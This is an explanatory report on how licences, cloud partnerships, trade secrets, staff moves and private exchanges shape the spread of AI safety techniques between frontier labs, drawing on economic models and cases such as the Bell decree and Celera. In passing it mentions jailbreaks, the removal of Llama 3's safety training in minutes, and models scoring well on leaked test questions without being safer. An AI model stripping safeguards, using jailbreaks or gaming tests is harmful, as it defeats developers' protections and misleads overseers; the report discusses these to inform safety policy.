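# How exclusive licences and cloud partnerships affect the spread of safety techniques between AI firms

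## How a safety technique passes from one AI firm to another

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These frontier labs also develop safety techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developer intends, testing whether it does, and protecting it from misuse and attack. Whether other labs end up using a technique depends partly on how hard it is to reproduce, and also on property rights and contracts. A lab may publish its work or keep it confidential, and may license it to one firm or to many. It may also lose some of that work when the researchers behind it change jobs.

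Cloud providers play a large part in how safety techniques pass between firms, because training a frontier model takes more computing power than most labs own. In a cloud partnership, a provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google supplies that power, and often money, in return for spending commitments, rights to distribute the lab's models or access to its technology. All three providers also build AI models, so the firm best placed to receive a lab's techniques is often a competitor.

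### Four things that can spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of a *training method*. People rank several answers that a model has given to the same request. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers published the idea in 2017, and OpenAI described its own version in detail in 2022, so any competent rival can learn how RLHF works, but doing it well is more expensive. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US competition regulator, describes the ranking as labour-intensive work that developers often hand to contractors, and adds that better results may take larger and more varied sets of rankings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest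 and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, and that it also makes models more helpful to users. Publishing such a method can therefore help competitors a good deal while giving attackers little, so the motive for keeping it private is mostly commercial.

A *safeguard* operates around a model already in service. A typical one is a filter that checks each request and blocks any for help with, say, making a weapon. Safeguards can be separated from the model they protect. In August 2026, for example, Amazon began offering eligible customers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work, a month after the same model had become generally available. The idea of a filter is easy to convey, but each firm has to tune its own to its model and customers. Publishing research on safeguards carries more risk than publishing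 research on RLHF. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, relatively unproblematic to publish, but say some research on resisting attack could teach adversaries how to defeat the defence.

*Tests* pass easily between firms. A test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and anyone who can send requests to a model can run it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of labs testing one another. Publishing a test can put its questions into the training data of later models, which may then score well without being safer. A published test for dangerous knowledge may also reveal some of that knowledge.

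The last kind is *security information*, such as a newly found jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Copying it takes seconds, and the same wording may work on several firms' models. Until the firms have a fix, any reader could use it in an attack; afterwards the information is much less useful. The finder of an ordinary software flaw usually tells the maker first and the public later, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI, cites earlier proposals to handle flaws in AI systems the same way. Publication is therefore the wrong way to share a new jailbreak, though it is the natural way to share a training method, and a count of published papers would miss most exchanges of security information.

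### Licences, trade secrets and know-how

A licence is permission to use technology that someone else owns. The owner can grant the same permission to others if the licence is non-exclusive, but agrees not to if it is exclusive. That restriction applies only within the scope of the licence, which can be narrower than the word "exclusive" suggests.

The licence for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, is one example. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would license the model exclusively. OpenAI (2020) did not call the licence exclusive in its own announcement, and assured existing and future customers that they could keep using GPT-3 through its API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code" behind GPT-3. Microsoft could therefore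 examine the code of a model that other firms could only use through the API.

An exclusive licence over a model does not by itself forbid the owner to publish a method. A promise not to license GPT-3 to anyone else does not cover a paper explaining how to train such a model. OpenAI published its paper on RLHF in 2022, two years after the Microsoft licence, and the models it described were versions of GPT-3. To prevent such a paper, a partner would need a separate promise of confidentiality, either in the licence contract or outside it.

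Confidentiality matters because most unpublished methods have no legal protection except as trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Owners usually limit who can see the information and have employees and partners sign confidentiality agreements, which bar them from disclosing it or using it outside an agreed purpose. Publication ends the protection permanently. Careless sharing can end it too, so even a lab that wants to help a rival has a reason to consult its lawyers first. The protection applies against people who take or leak a secret, but not against anyone who works out the same method honestly.

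Some of what a lab knows is know-how, which is hard to write down. It is the practical knowledge of how to make a method work, such as which data to throw away or what the early signs of a failing training run look like. The FTC study quotes an internal document in which a cloud provider hoped that its partner would help it learn the "art" of refining and reinforcing models more quickly. According to another document from the study, "only a few" groups in the world understood the methodology for training large language models.

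### The channels

*Open publication* spreads ideas, sometimes code, and, if a developer releases a model with open weights, the model's numbers, which anyone may download. Know-how mostly stays with the firm that did the research, which also decides what to publish and may release only part of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its own intellectual property. Vetted outside testers and government agencies may receive unredacted versions, but the policy does not list rival labs among the recipients. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more orderly form of partial release, with four levels that separate the evidence for a technique from its implementation. The proposal is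 modelled on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. A rival reading such a release would learn that a technique works but would still have to work out how to implement it.

A *licence* can cover code, weights and documented methods, depending on the contract. The owner can refuse to grant one, and an exclusive licensee can enforce the owner's promise to refuse everyone else. According to the FTC study, more than one of the partnerships it examined gave the cloud provider access to some of the lab's core technology, which in the study includes models, training methods and source code.

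A firm can receive a finished model without learning how its developer built it or made it safe. Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had been examining the algorithms behind OpenAI's models, as Microsoft's intellectual property rights allowed. But on a video call a few months later, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information, Suleyman was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it got its new model, o1, to reason before answering. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and reasoning is a capability, not a safety technique. However, a lab could withhold the details of a safety method in the same way, even from a partner running the model on its own servers.

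*Use through a cloud platform* passes on even less. The customer sends requests and gets answers shaped by the developer's safety training and perhaps its safeguards, but sees neither the weights nor the method. The customer can still observe the model's behaviour and imitate it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, and the FTC study found at least one cloud provider that planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The lab can forbid this in its terms of use, and either the lab or the cloud provider can cut a customer off. Enforcing the ban is harder, since a request made for distillation may look like any other.

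*People* carry the know-how that the other channels leave out. They may change employers or go on secondment, working inside a partner firm while staying on their own firm's payroll. One company in the FTC study called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. In some deals, a large firm hires a start-up's experts, licenses its technology and pays a fee, without buying the company. Suleyman came to Microsoft in March 2024 through such a deal with Inflection. An employer can hold departing staff to their confidentiality agreements but cannot easily police what they remember. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce most clauses that bar an employee from joining a competitor.

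In a *private exchange*, two or more labs share material directly, or through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. They can share anything they agree on, and Felstead's list includes training methods, test results and reports of incidents and near-misses. This makes private exchange the obvious channel for material too sensitive to publish. Any lab can refuse to share, and a contract with a cloud partner might prevent it from sharing. Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may also deter labs, even where the law would permit the exchange.

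In *independent rediscovery*, a firm develops a technique without getting it from another firm, although news that a rival has solved the problem is often a useful hint. Trade secret law cannot block this. A patent could, but its owner must publish the invention. Rediscovery makes the spread of techniques harder to measure, because two firms with similar methods may have learned nothing from each other. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes MAI-Thinking-1, the first reasoning model that Microsoft built without distilling or adapting another developer's. Although this looks like rediscovery, an outsider cannot tell how much Microsoft's engineers had already learned from OpenAI's technology, which the company had been able to access for years.

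### The main partnerships

The FTC study covered the three largest partnerships at the time: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have made deals with each other's cloud partners. Anthropic (2025) announced a deal with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia that put its Claude models on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In April 2026 Microsoft gave up the exclusivity of its OpenAI licence, and OpenAI brought its models to Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, 2026). In October it brought them to Google's cloud too (Fried, 2026).

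| Cloud provider | Lab | Date of announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | July 2019 | FTC |
| Google | Anthropic | 2023 | FTC |
| Amazon | Anthropic | September 2023 | FTC |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Amazon | OpenAI | April 2026 (sale of models) | OpenAI |
| Google | OpenAI | 2025 (computing); October 2026 (sale of models) | Directions on Microsoft; Fried |

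Both labs now have agreements to sell through all three of the big American clouds. A provider that only resells a model may know little more about how it was made than customers do, so readers can no longer tell from a list of these deals who can see a lab's methods.

### Reaching a partner, reaching rivals, and use

Three questions about these arrangements are easily confused. The first is whether a technique reaches the partner. Contracts record what a partner has a right to receive, but the episode over o1 suggests that a partner can have that right and still lack a working explanation. The FTC study goes further than contracts because its staff read internal documents. However, it does not reveal which company wrote what, relies on company submissions that end in September 2024, and does not separate safety techniques from other technology.

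A safety technique may reach a firm's partner but not rivals outside the partnership, as when a seconded engineer teaches the partner something that no other firm ever learns. If the firm publishes the technique in a paper, it reaches the partner and rivals on the same day, regardless of the licence terms for the model.

A firm that receives a safety technique may not use it. It may read the papers on RLHF and decide that the human rankings cost too much. It may also remove a protection that came with a model. Meta released Llama 3 with open weights, so anyone who downloaded it also received the results of Meta's safety training. The 2024 paper *Badllama 3*, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, showed how to remove the effects of that training in minutes. Evidence of use has to come from the recipient's side, such as its own account of how it trains its models or tests of how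 they behave.

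## What economic models predict

Economists have mostly studied licensing and AI races separately. Models of licensing explain when a firm sells an invention to a competitor, but the invention usually just lowers production costs. Models of AI races include the danger of a disaster, but the racers seldom sign contracts with each other. Neither kind of model can predict what a particular lab will do, but together they suggest which features of a technique, a contract and a market make sharing likely, and when sharing would prevent accidents.

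### Why ideas are hard to sell

Information can be expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that society does best if anyone can use an existing invention for the cost of passing it on. But the inventor then earns little from it and has little reason to pay for the research. Patents and trade secrets restore the reward by keeping some users out. Arrow therefore expected private firms to do too little research and other firms to make too little use of the results.

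Selling an idea is also difficult because of what economists call the disclosure problem. In Arrow's words, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and a buyer who already has the information need not pay for it. Suppose a lab offers to sell a rival a new way to train models to resist jailbreaks. The rival will want evidence that the method works on models like its own. The more the lab explains, the less it has left to sell, but if it explains too little, the rival will not offer much. Arrow thought buyers might base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. An unusually good technique would then sell for the price of an average one, so its owner might decide not to sell.

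The problem would disappear if the seller kept full control over the use of an idea after showing it. A confidentiality agreement gives a lab some of that control. Arrow doubted that the law could ever provide full control, because using information tends to reveal it and staff change jobs. The problem is smaller for safety techniques when a rival can check that a technique works without learning how, which is sometimes possible by attacking a model that already has it. But this test wouldn't show whether the technique works as well on the rival's own model.

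A broad licence signed in advance also eases the disclosure problem, because the partner pays for access to whatever the lab develops over several years and does not have to price each method. A cloud partner may therefore see techniques that an outside rival never gets to evaluate.

### When a firm licenses to a competitor

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a market with two producers. One acquires an innovation and may license it to the other for a fixed fee before they compete for customers. In this model, the owner will not license a major innovation, but equally efficient firms will tend to license minor ones.

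A fee only moves money from one firm to the other, so both can gain from a licence only if it raises their combined profit. Licensing a minor innovation can do this, because it lowers the second firm's costs and leaves competition much as it was. A major innovation might let its owner take most of the market and charge high prices. Licensing it would bring back a strong competitor, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Katz and Shapiro also found that if one of the two firms would refuse to license the innovation, that firm ends up with it. An innovation can be worth most to a firm that intends to keep it from its competitor, which helps explain why a partner might pay extra for an exclusive licence.

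A firm can also use licensing to discourage a rival's research. In *Deterrence by market sharing*, Gallini (1984) considered an established firm that licenses its technology to a potential entrant. The established firm gives up part of the market, but the entrant has less reason to develop a better technology of its own. In AI, a rival that can cheaply license an adequate filter might stop working on a better one. However, Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, counted it as a benefit that firms no longer waste money on research that licensing makes unnecessary.

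Traditional licensing models assume that a technology has a single owner. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, dropped that assumption and found that competition between owners of alternative technologies leads them to license. Refusing to license protects a firm less if its rival can get a comparable technology elsewhere. This makes licensing more likely for a kind of safeguard that several labs have built than for a method that only one lab understands.

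Even a licensed technology may go unused. Poddar (2025) found that under a fixed fee, this happens with small innovations but not large ones. This is discouraging when combined with Katz and Shapiro's result, because the innovations that firms are most willing to license are also the most likely to go unused.

AI firms have one reason to share safety techniques that does not apply to cost-cutting inventions. An accident at one firm may reduce public trust in the others or bring regulation on all of them, so each firm has some stake in its rivals' safety.

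### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one lab owns a safety technique that would cut a rival's probability of an accident by 4 percentage points. An accident at the rival would cost the rival 1,000 and, through lost public trust, cost the owner 500. Sharing the technique would cost the owner 30 in lost competitive advantage. Competition passes that 30 on to customers through lower prices or better service, so the rival does not keep it.

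| Effect of sharing, before any fee | Owner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents at the rival | +20 (4% of 500) | +40 (4% of 1,000) |
| Lost competitive advantage | −30 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | +40 |

If the owner gives the technique away, it gains 20 and loses 30, a net loss of 10. It therefore engages in safety hoarding, which means keeping useful safety research private for commercial advantage. But the rival would gain 40 from the technique, so any fee between 10 and 40 would leave both firms better off, with a joint gain of 30.

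The disclosure problem can prevent this trade. The rival would pay up to 40 for a technique it knew worked. If it cannot check the owner's claim, it will pay at most 40 times the probability it assigns to that claim. This reaches the owner's minimum of 10 only if the probability is at least one in four.

Suppose the owner has already given its cloud partner an exclusive licence covering the technique. The owner then needs the partner's consent to license it to the rival. If the partner would lose 20 from facing a safer competitor, the two labs can compensate it out of their joint gain of 30 and still benefit. The trade fails if the partner would lose 35, or if it simply refuses. The owner doesn't need the partner's consent if the exclusive licence covers only a model and not the method.

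Legal and negotiating costs can stop the trade even without an exclusive licence. The labs have to define what they are sharing, protect the owner's trade secrets and make sure that antitrust law allows the exchange. If this costs more than 30 in total, the labs are better off not trading. Which lab pays the lawyers doesn't affect whether they trade, because they can adjust the fee for the technique to compensate.

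Neither firm counts the effects on customers or the wider public. Customers gain the 30 that the owner loses, so including them raises the value of sharing to 60. If an accident would also do 2,000 of damage to the wider public, cutting its probability by 4 points adds another 80, for a total of 140. The firms will still abandon the trade if it costs them more than 30. At a cost of 50, they would pass up an exchange that would leave society 90 better off. Private sharing will therefore be too rare even where no contract forbids it, unless liability or regulation makes the firms pay for more of the harm.

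### Racing and risk compensation

Race models drop the example's assumption that the rival changes nothing else after it gets the technique. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* represents the enmity between the teams.

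Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team's equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. When μ and *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the probability to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower enmity.

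In the model, information usually makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the 50 per cent case learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the probability of disaster rises to two in three. This is an argument against revealing who is ahead, not against sharing safety techniques. But the two can be hard to separate, because labs that test each other's models for safety may also learn how capable those models are.

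*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is more favourable to openness, because the labs in its model can share the capabilities themselves. Three labs race through a period in which AI speeds up AI research. Each wants the commercial prize for finishing first but considers only its own share of the danger. In a scenario taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common limit on research extends the period to 69 months and reduces the probability to about 4 per cent. Labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow down just as much, since none can get ahead. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every lab's computing power lowers the probability only to about 54 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that better safety knowledge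 achieves less in a race than changing the reward for speed.

Safety knowledge can affect how quickly rivals deploy a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Once it knows enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it without risk.

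In one calculation by Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, the state that is behind can hold back as long as the powerful version carries more than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Below that level, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety technique that cut the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below would make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements do help, because both states are already deploying their most powerful version. Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would accept the risk anyway. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially.

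Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose a firm shares a safety technique with a rival, and it cuts the rival's probability of an accident from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. The rival then tests less and releases its model sooner. If this adds 4 percentage points of risk, the probability returns to 10 per cent.

The trade may fail well before that. Each extra point of risk costs the rival 10 and the owner 5. If all the rival's earnings from releasing sooner come from the owner's lost sales, 2 extra points cancel the joint gain of 30. Between 2 and 4 points, sharing would still prevent accidents, but no fee would suit both firms.

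The technique can make accidents more common only if it changes the rival's choice between a cautious and a fast release. Suppose the cautious release has a 10 per cent risk of an accident, and the fast one has a 16 per cent risk but earns an extra 50. If the added risk raises the expected loss by 60, the rival chooses the cautious release. A technique that cut both risks by 4 points would leave that comparison unchanged. But with a technique that cuts only the risk of the fast release, to 12 per cent, the added risk raises the expected loss by just 20. The rival then releases fast, and its probability of an accident rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The calculation by Stafford and colleagues has this form, because the powerful version becomes safer while the risk of the weaker one stays at 5 per cent.

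Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model in which every AI company receives the same safety breakthrough. Competition can cancel the whole benefit, particularly if the improvement is small and the companies were already fairly careful. But Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on two restrictive assumptions. If companies are already building the most capable systems they can, they have little room to speed up, so better safety does reduce risk.

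Safety progress can even encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-maximising firms that continually choose how fast to advance. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to sustain a safe pace, though racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is low enough. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research makes a gamble less dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it shortens the wait until the firms can advance safely. A technique that speeds up testing would fit the second description better than one that makes an untested AI model slightly less likely to fail.

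It may also matter who receives the technique. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though a game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how companies behave. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that, when enmity is high, a capable laggard may become more careful once it catches up. Helping a rival that had no realistic chance of winning could instead make it less careful, by giving it a reason to take risks.

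The owner could also attach conditions to the technique. In *The IAEA Solution*, another model of rivalry between states, a leader shares technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A licence could similarly require the rival to complete certain tests before each release, although the owner would need a way to verify this.

### The case for exclusivity

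Exclusive licences can hinder the spread of an existing technique, but they can also fund research that would not otherwise happen. Suppose that the technique in the invented example costs 60 to develop and is worth 35 to the lab in its own products. Licensing it to the rival for 25, the middle of the possible price range, would add only 15, because the lab would lose 10 by sharing it. The total of 50 does not cover the development cost, so the lab does not do the research. If a cloud partner that does not compete with the lab offers 40 for an exclusive licence, the total rises to 75 and the research goes ahead. The rival does not get the technique, but it would not have got it without the exclusive deal either, because the lab would not have developed it.

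Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a reason to expect such shortfalls. In Tsoy's model, a language model provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains over access fees with several competing firms that build products on the language model and bear the cost of any accidents. The provider may invest too little because the fees give it only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy covers everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. The analysis also leaves out exclusive contracts, but a partner that committed its money before the research began could plausibly remove part of the problem. Ordinary licensing may not, since Katz and Shapiro found that it can reduce the returns to innovation if the licensee captures most of the gains.

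This argument justifies exclusivity only for research that the lab would not otherwise have done. Labs have other motives for safety research, and Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting models. An exclusive partner's money can also fund faster capability research as easily as safety research. The choice is hardest for basic research. Arrow thought such research would rarely be profitable for a firm unless it could stop others from using the results, but doing so holds back all the work that might have built on them. Arrow preferred that governments and other non-profit bodies fund it.

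### Predictions that evidence could test

- Labs should share minor techniques more readily than ones that bring a large commercial advantage. OpenAI's detailed paper on RLHF, a commercially valuable method, is an awkward case. More cases like it would suggest that licensing models leave out something important, such as researchers' wish to publish.
- If exclusive licences are what prevents sharing, owners should start licensing their techniques to other firms when exclusivity ends, as it did for Microsoft's OpenAI licence in April 2026. If they still refuse, rivalry or legal cost is the likelier explanation.
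- Lower legal and negotiating costs should lead to more exchanges, mainly of techniques whose joint value to the firms is modest. Firms already had enough reason to trade the most valuable ones.
- Labs should share free of charge when an accident at one would badly hurt the others. In the invented example, the owner would give its technique away if an accident at the rival cost it more than 750. Warnings about jailbreaks that work on several firms' models are a natural place to look.
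- If risk compensation is strong, firms that adopt a technique should go on to test less, release sooner or offer riskier features. Accidents should then fall by less than trials of the technique had suggested.
- If exclusivity finances safety research, labs with exclusive deals should spend more on safety than similar labs without them, and safety spending should fall when the deals end. Higher research spending overall would not be enough to confirm this.

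## What other industries show about exclusivity and sharing

Outsiders cannot yet test most of these predictions on AI firms, because the firms have signed only a few large partnerships and keep many of the terms private. Older industries offer better evidence, including natural experiments. In these, a new law or court order changes the rules for some firms or workers but not others, and researchers use the unaffected group to estimate what would have happened without the change. Good natural experiments exist for patents, contracts and staff moves, but they measure innovation or job changes in general, not the spread of safety techniques. The evidence about safety itself comes from a court case, a famous patent and a set of interviews, which are more informative about firms' motives but much worse for separating cause from coincidence.

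### Opening up one firm's technology

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that also made its own equipment. The government alleged that Bell kept competitors out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force, free of charge. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

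*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted the later patents that cited these inventions to measure how much other companies built on them. The version published in 2020 compares the Bell patents with closely matched patents from other firms. In the first five years, the decree raised other companies' citations of Bell patents by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Small firms find it harder to negotiate licences, so they had the most to gain when they no longer needed to.

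All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Bell's manufacturing arm and refused to connect other companies' telephones. A competitor could now use Bell's patents but had almost nobody to sell to. Frontier labs do not have this problem, because they can apply a rival's safety technique to models they already sell. A start-up that sells safeguards might face it if its customers get their models from a cloud provider that offers its own safeguard.

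The decree did not badly damage Bell's own research. Bell built less on its earlier patents, but the drop was smaller than the increase at other companies. However, Bell was a monopoly with regulated profits and did not compete in the industries where the patents proved most useful. A frontier lab that had to license its methods to direct competitors would have more to lose, so the Bell case does not refute the argument that exclusivity pays for research.

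Patents are public, so the decree gave other firms permission to use inventions they could already read about. A similar order would do little to spread a lab's trade secrets unless it also forced the lab to reveal them, and even then rivals might lack the know-how to use them.

Bell's earlier licensing of the transistor suggests how much know-how matters. In 1952, while the antitrust case was still running, Bell offered its transistor patents to any company for an advance payment of $25,000. It also held a nine-day symposium where more than 100 people from almost 40 companies learned manufacturing techniques, including practical knowledge that Bell had not written down. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, again used matched patents for comparison and found a jump in inventions that built on the transistor. The companies that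 attended responded especially strongly relative to their usual rate of patenting. That may partly reflect their existing interest in transistors, and inventors who had not attended still produced most of the additional patents. When Bell cut its royalty from 5 to 2 per cent of the selling price in 1953, Nagler and colleagues found no further increase. If AI is similar, a lab that wants rivals to adopt a technique should worry less about the price of a licence than about offering one and sending someone to explain the method.

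The biotechnology firm Celera relied on contracts instead of patents, which makes its case closer to AI. Around 2000, Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human genes, or read the order of the chemical units in their DNA. In 2001 it let anyone view its data. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to develop products. Celera's control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

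Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes that Celera controlled for part of this period. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3 per cent of Celera's genes, compared with 5.4 per cent of other genes sequenced in the same year. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the public project chose to start with some genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had already published about each gene. The study also examined whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and compared genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Celera's control appears to have reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

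The delay also had lasting effects. Annual research on the genes freed in 2003 soon caught up with research on those freed in 2002, but the total knowledge about them remained smaller. The results are consistent with each extra year of control permanently losing one year of research. This is worrying for AI, where methods can go out of date within months. If a safety technique stays exclusive for two years, other labs' models may no longer resemble the ones it was designed for by the time they get it.

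Celera's control held back research even though the company wanted to sell licences. Williams attributes this to the difficulty of reaching a deal. A company that develops a test before it has a licence has already spent its research money, so it is in a weak position to bargain. A company that foresees this may never start. Negotiating first would avoid the problem, but Celera might not know how much the test would cost to develop and could ask for too much. An AI firm would be in the same weak position if it built a product around another firm's safeguard before agreeing on a price.

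These results do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and earlier sequencing would have benefited everyone. Exclusive rights also do not always hold back later work. Nagler and colleagues cite a study by Sampat and Williams that found gene patents had no effect on follow-on research.

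### Restricting where staff can work

Michigan had refused since 1905 to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar departing staff from joining a competitor. In 1985 the state legislature repealed the ban as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently by accident. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes as a reason for the bill, and a local lawyer recalled that the change came "out of the blue". The accident is useful to researchers because it means the law did not change in response to a trend in how often people switched jobs.

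Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, a draft of a paper published the following year, followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform. They counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. The comparison group was inventors in ten other states, including California, that did not enforce non-competes. After the reform, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to that group. Mobility in Michigan did not fall, but it did not rise as it did elsewhere.

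The effect was stronger for narrow specialists and for inventors whose patents drew heavily on their own employer's earlier work. Many safety researchers at frontier labs probably fit both descriptions. They may be the only people who know how to make a technique work, and they could use that knowledge in few places other than a direct competitor.

Marx and colleagues measured the movement of inventors, who may not bring useful methods with them when they change jobs. California does not enforce most non-competes, so the result does not currently apply to labs there. But know-how would probably spread more slowly if the state changed its law, or if labs moved their safety teams to a state that enforces such clauses.

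Employers argue that non-competes encourage firms to invest in research by stopping staff from taking the results to a competitor, which resembles the case for exclusive licences. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei used changes in state law to test this argument. Stricter enforcement led firms to spend more on research and development, but it also reduced job mobility and the number of patents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the drop in patents reflects a real loss of innovation. Research spending is therefore a poor measure of whether exclusivity works. An exclusive deal could lead a lab to spend more on safety while the industry as a whole learned less.

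### Sharing without competing

In the American car industry, the government argued that an agreement to share patents, rather than a restriction on sharing them, had become an obstacle to pollution control. In 1955 the big carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on devices for controlling air pollution from cars. According to The Pop History Dig, a history website, the Justice Department sued American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and their trade association in January 1969 for conspiring since 1953 to delay such devices. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing, making or installing the devices, or in buying patents from outsiders.

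Time magazine reported that the government claimed the carmakers finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The government also said the carmakers had used the cross-licensing agreement to limit what they would pay for outsiders' patents. That would have weakened the incentive for anyone else to solve the problem.

The alleged scheme makes economic sense. A pollution control added up to $50 to the price of a car at the time, but most of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. A carmaker that installed one early might still have gained, for example by impressing regulators or forcing its competitors to follow. If all the carmakers shared the technology and agreed that nobody would go first, each would give up the chance of this advantage but would no longer have to fear a competitor gaining it. Removing the prize for getting ahead made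 the public safer in Gan's race model, but it would have done harm here because the prize was for introducing a protection.

Chrysler replied that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and the settlement gave this objection some force. As summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the consent decree of October 1969 prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The decree was meant to restore competition, but it also blocked one way a good technique might have spread.

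The government later agreed to let the restrictions expire. In 1981 the court withdrew its approval because the Justice Department had not filed the required explanation of how their expiry would affect competition. The two sides then agreed on a revised decree without a trial or any finding of fact (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Modified Final Judgment*, 1982).

That leaves the most important allegation unproven. Private plaintiffs also sued over the 1955 agreement, but in its 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that they had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The case shows how a sharing agreement could slow the adoption of a protection, but it does not establish how much the 1955 agreement did so.

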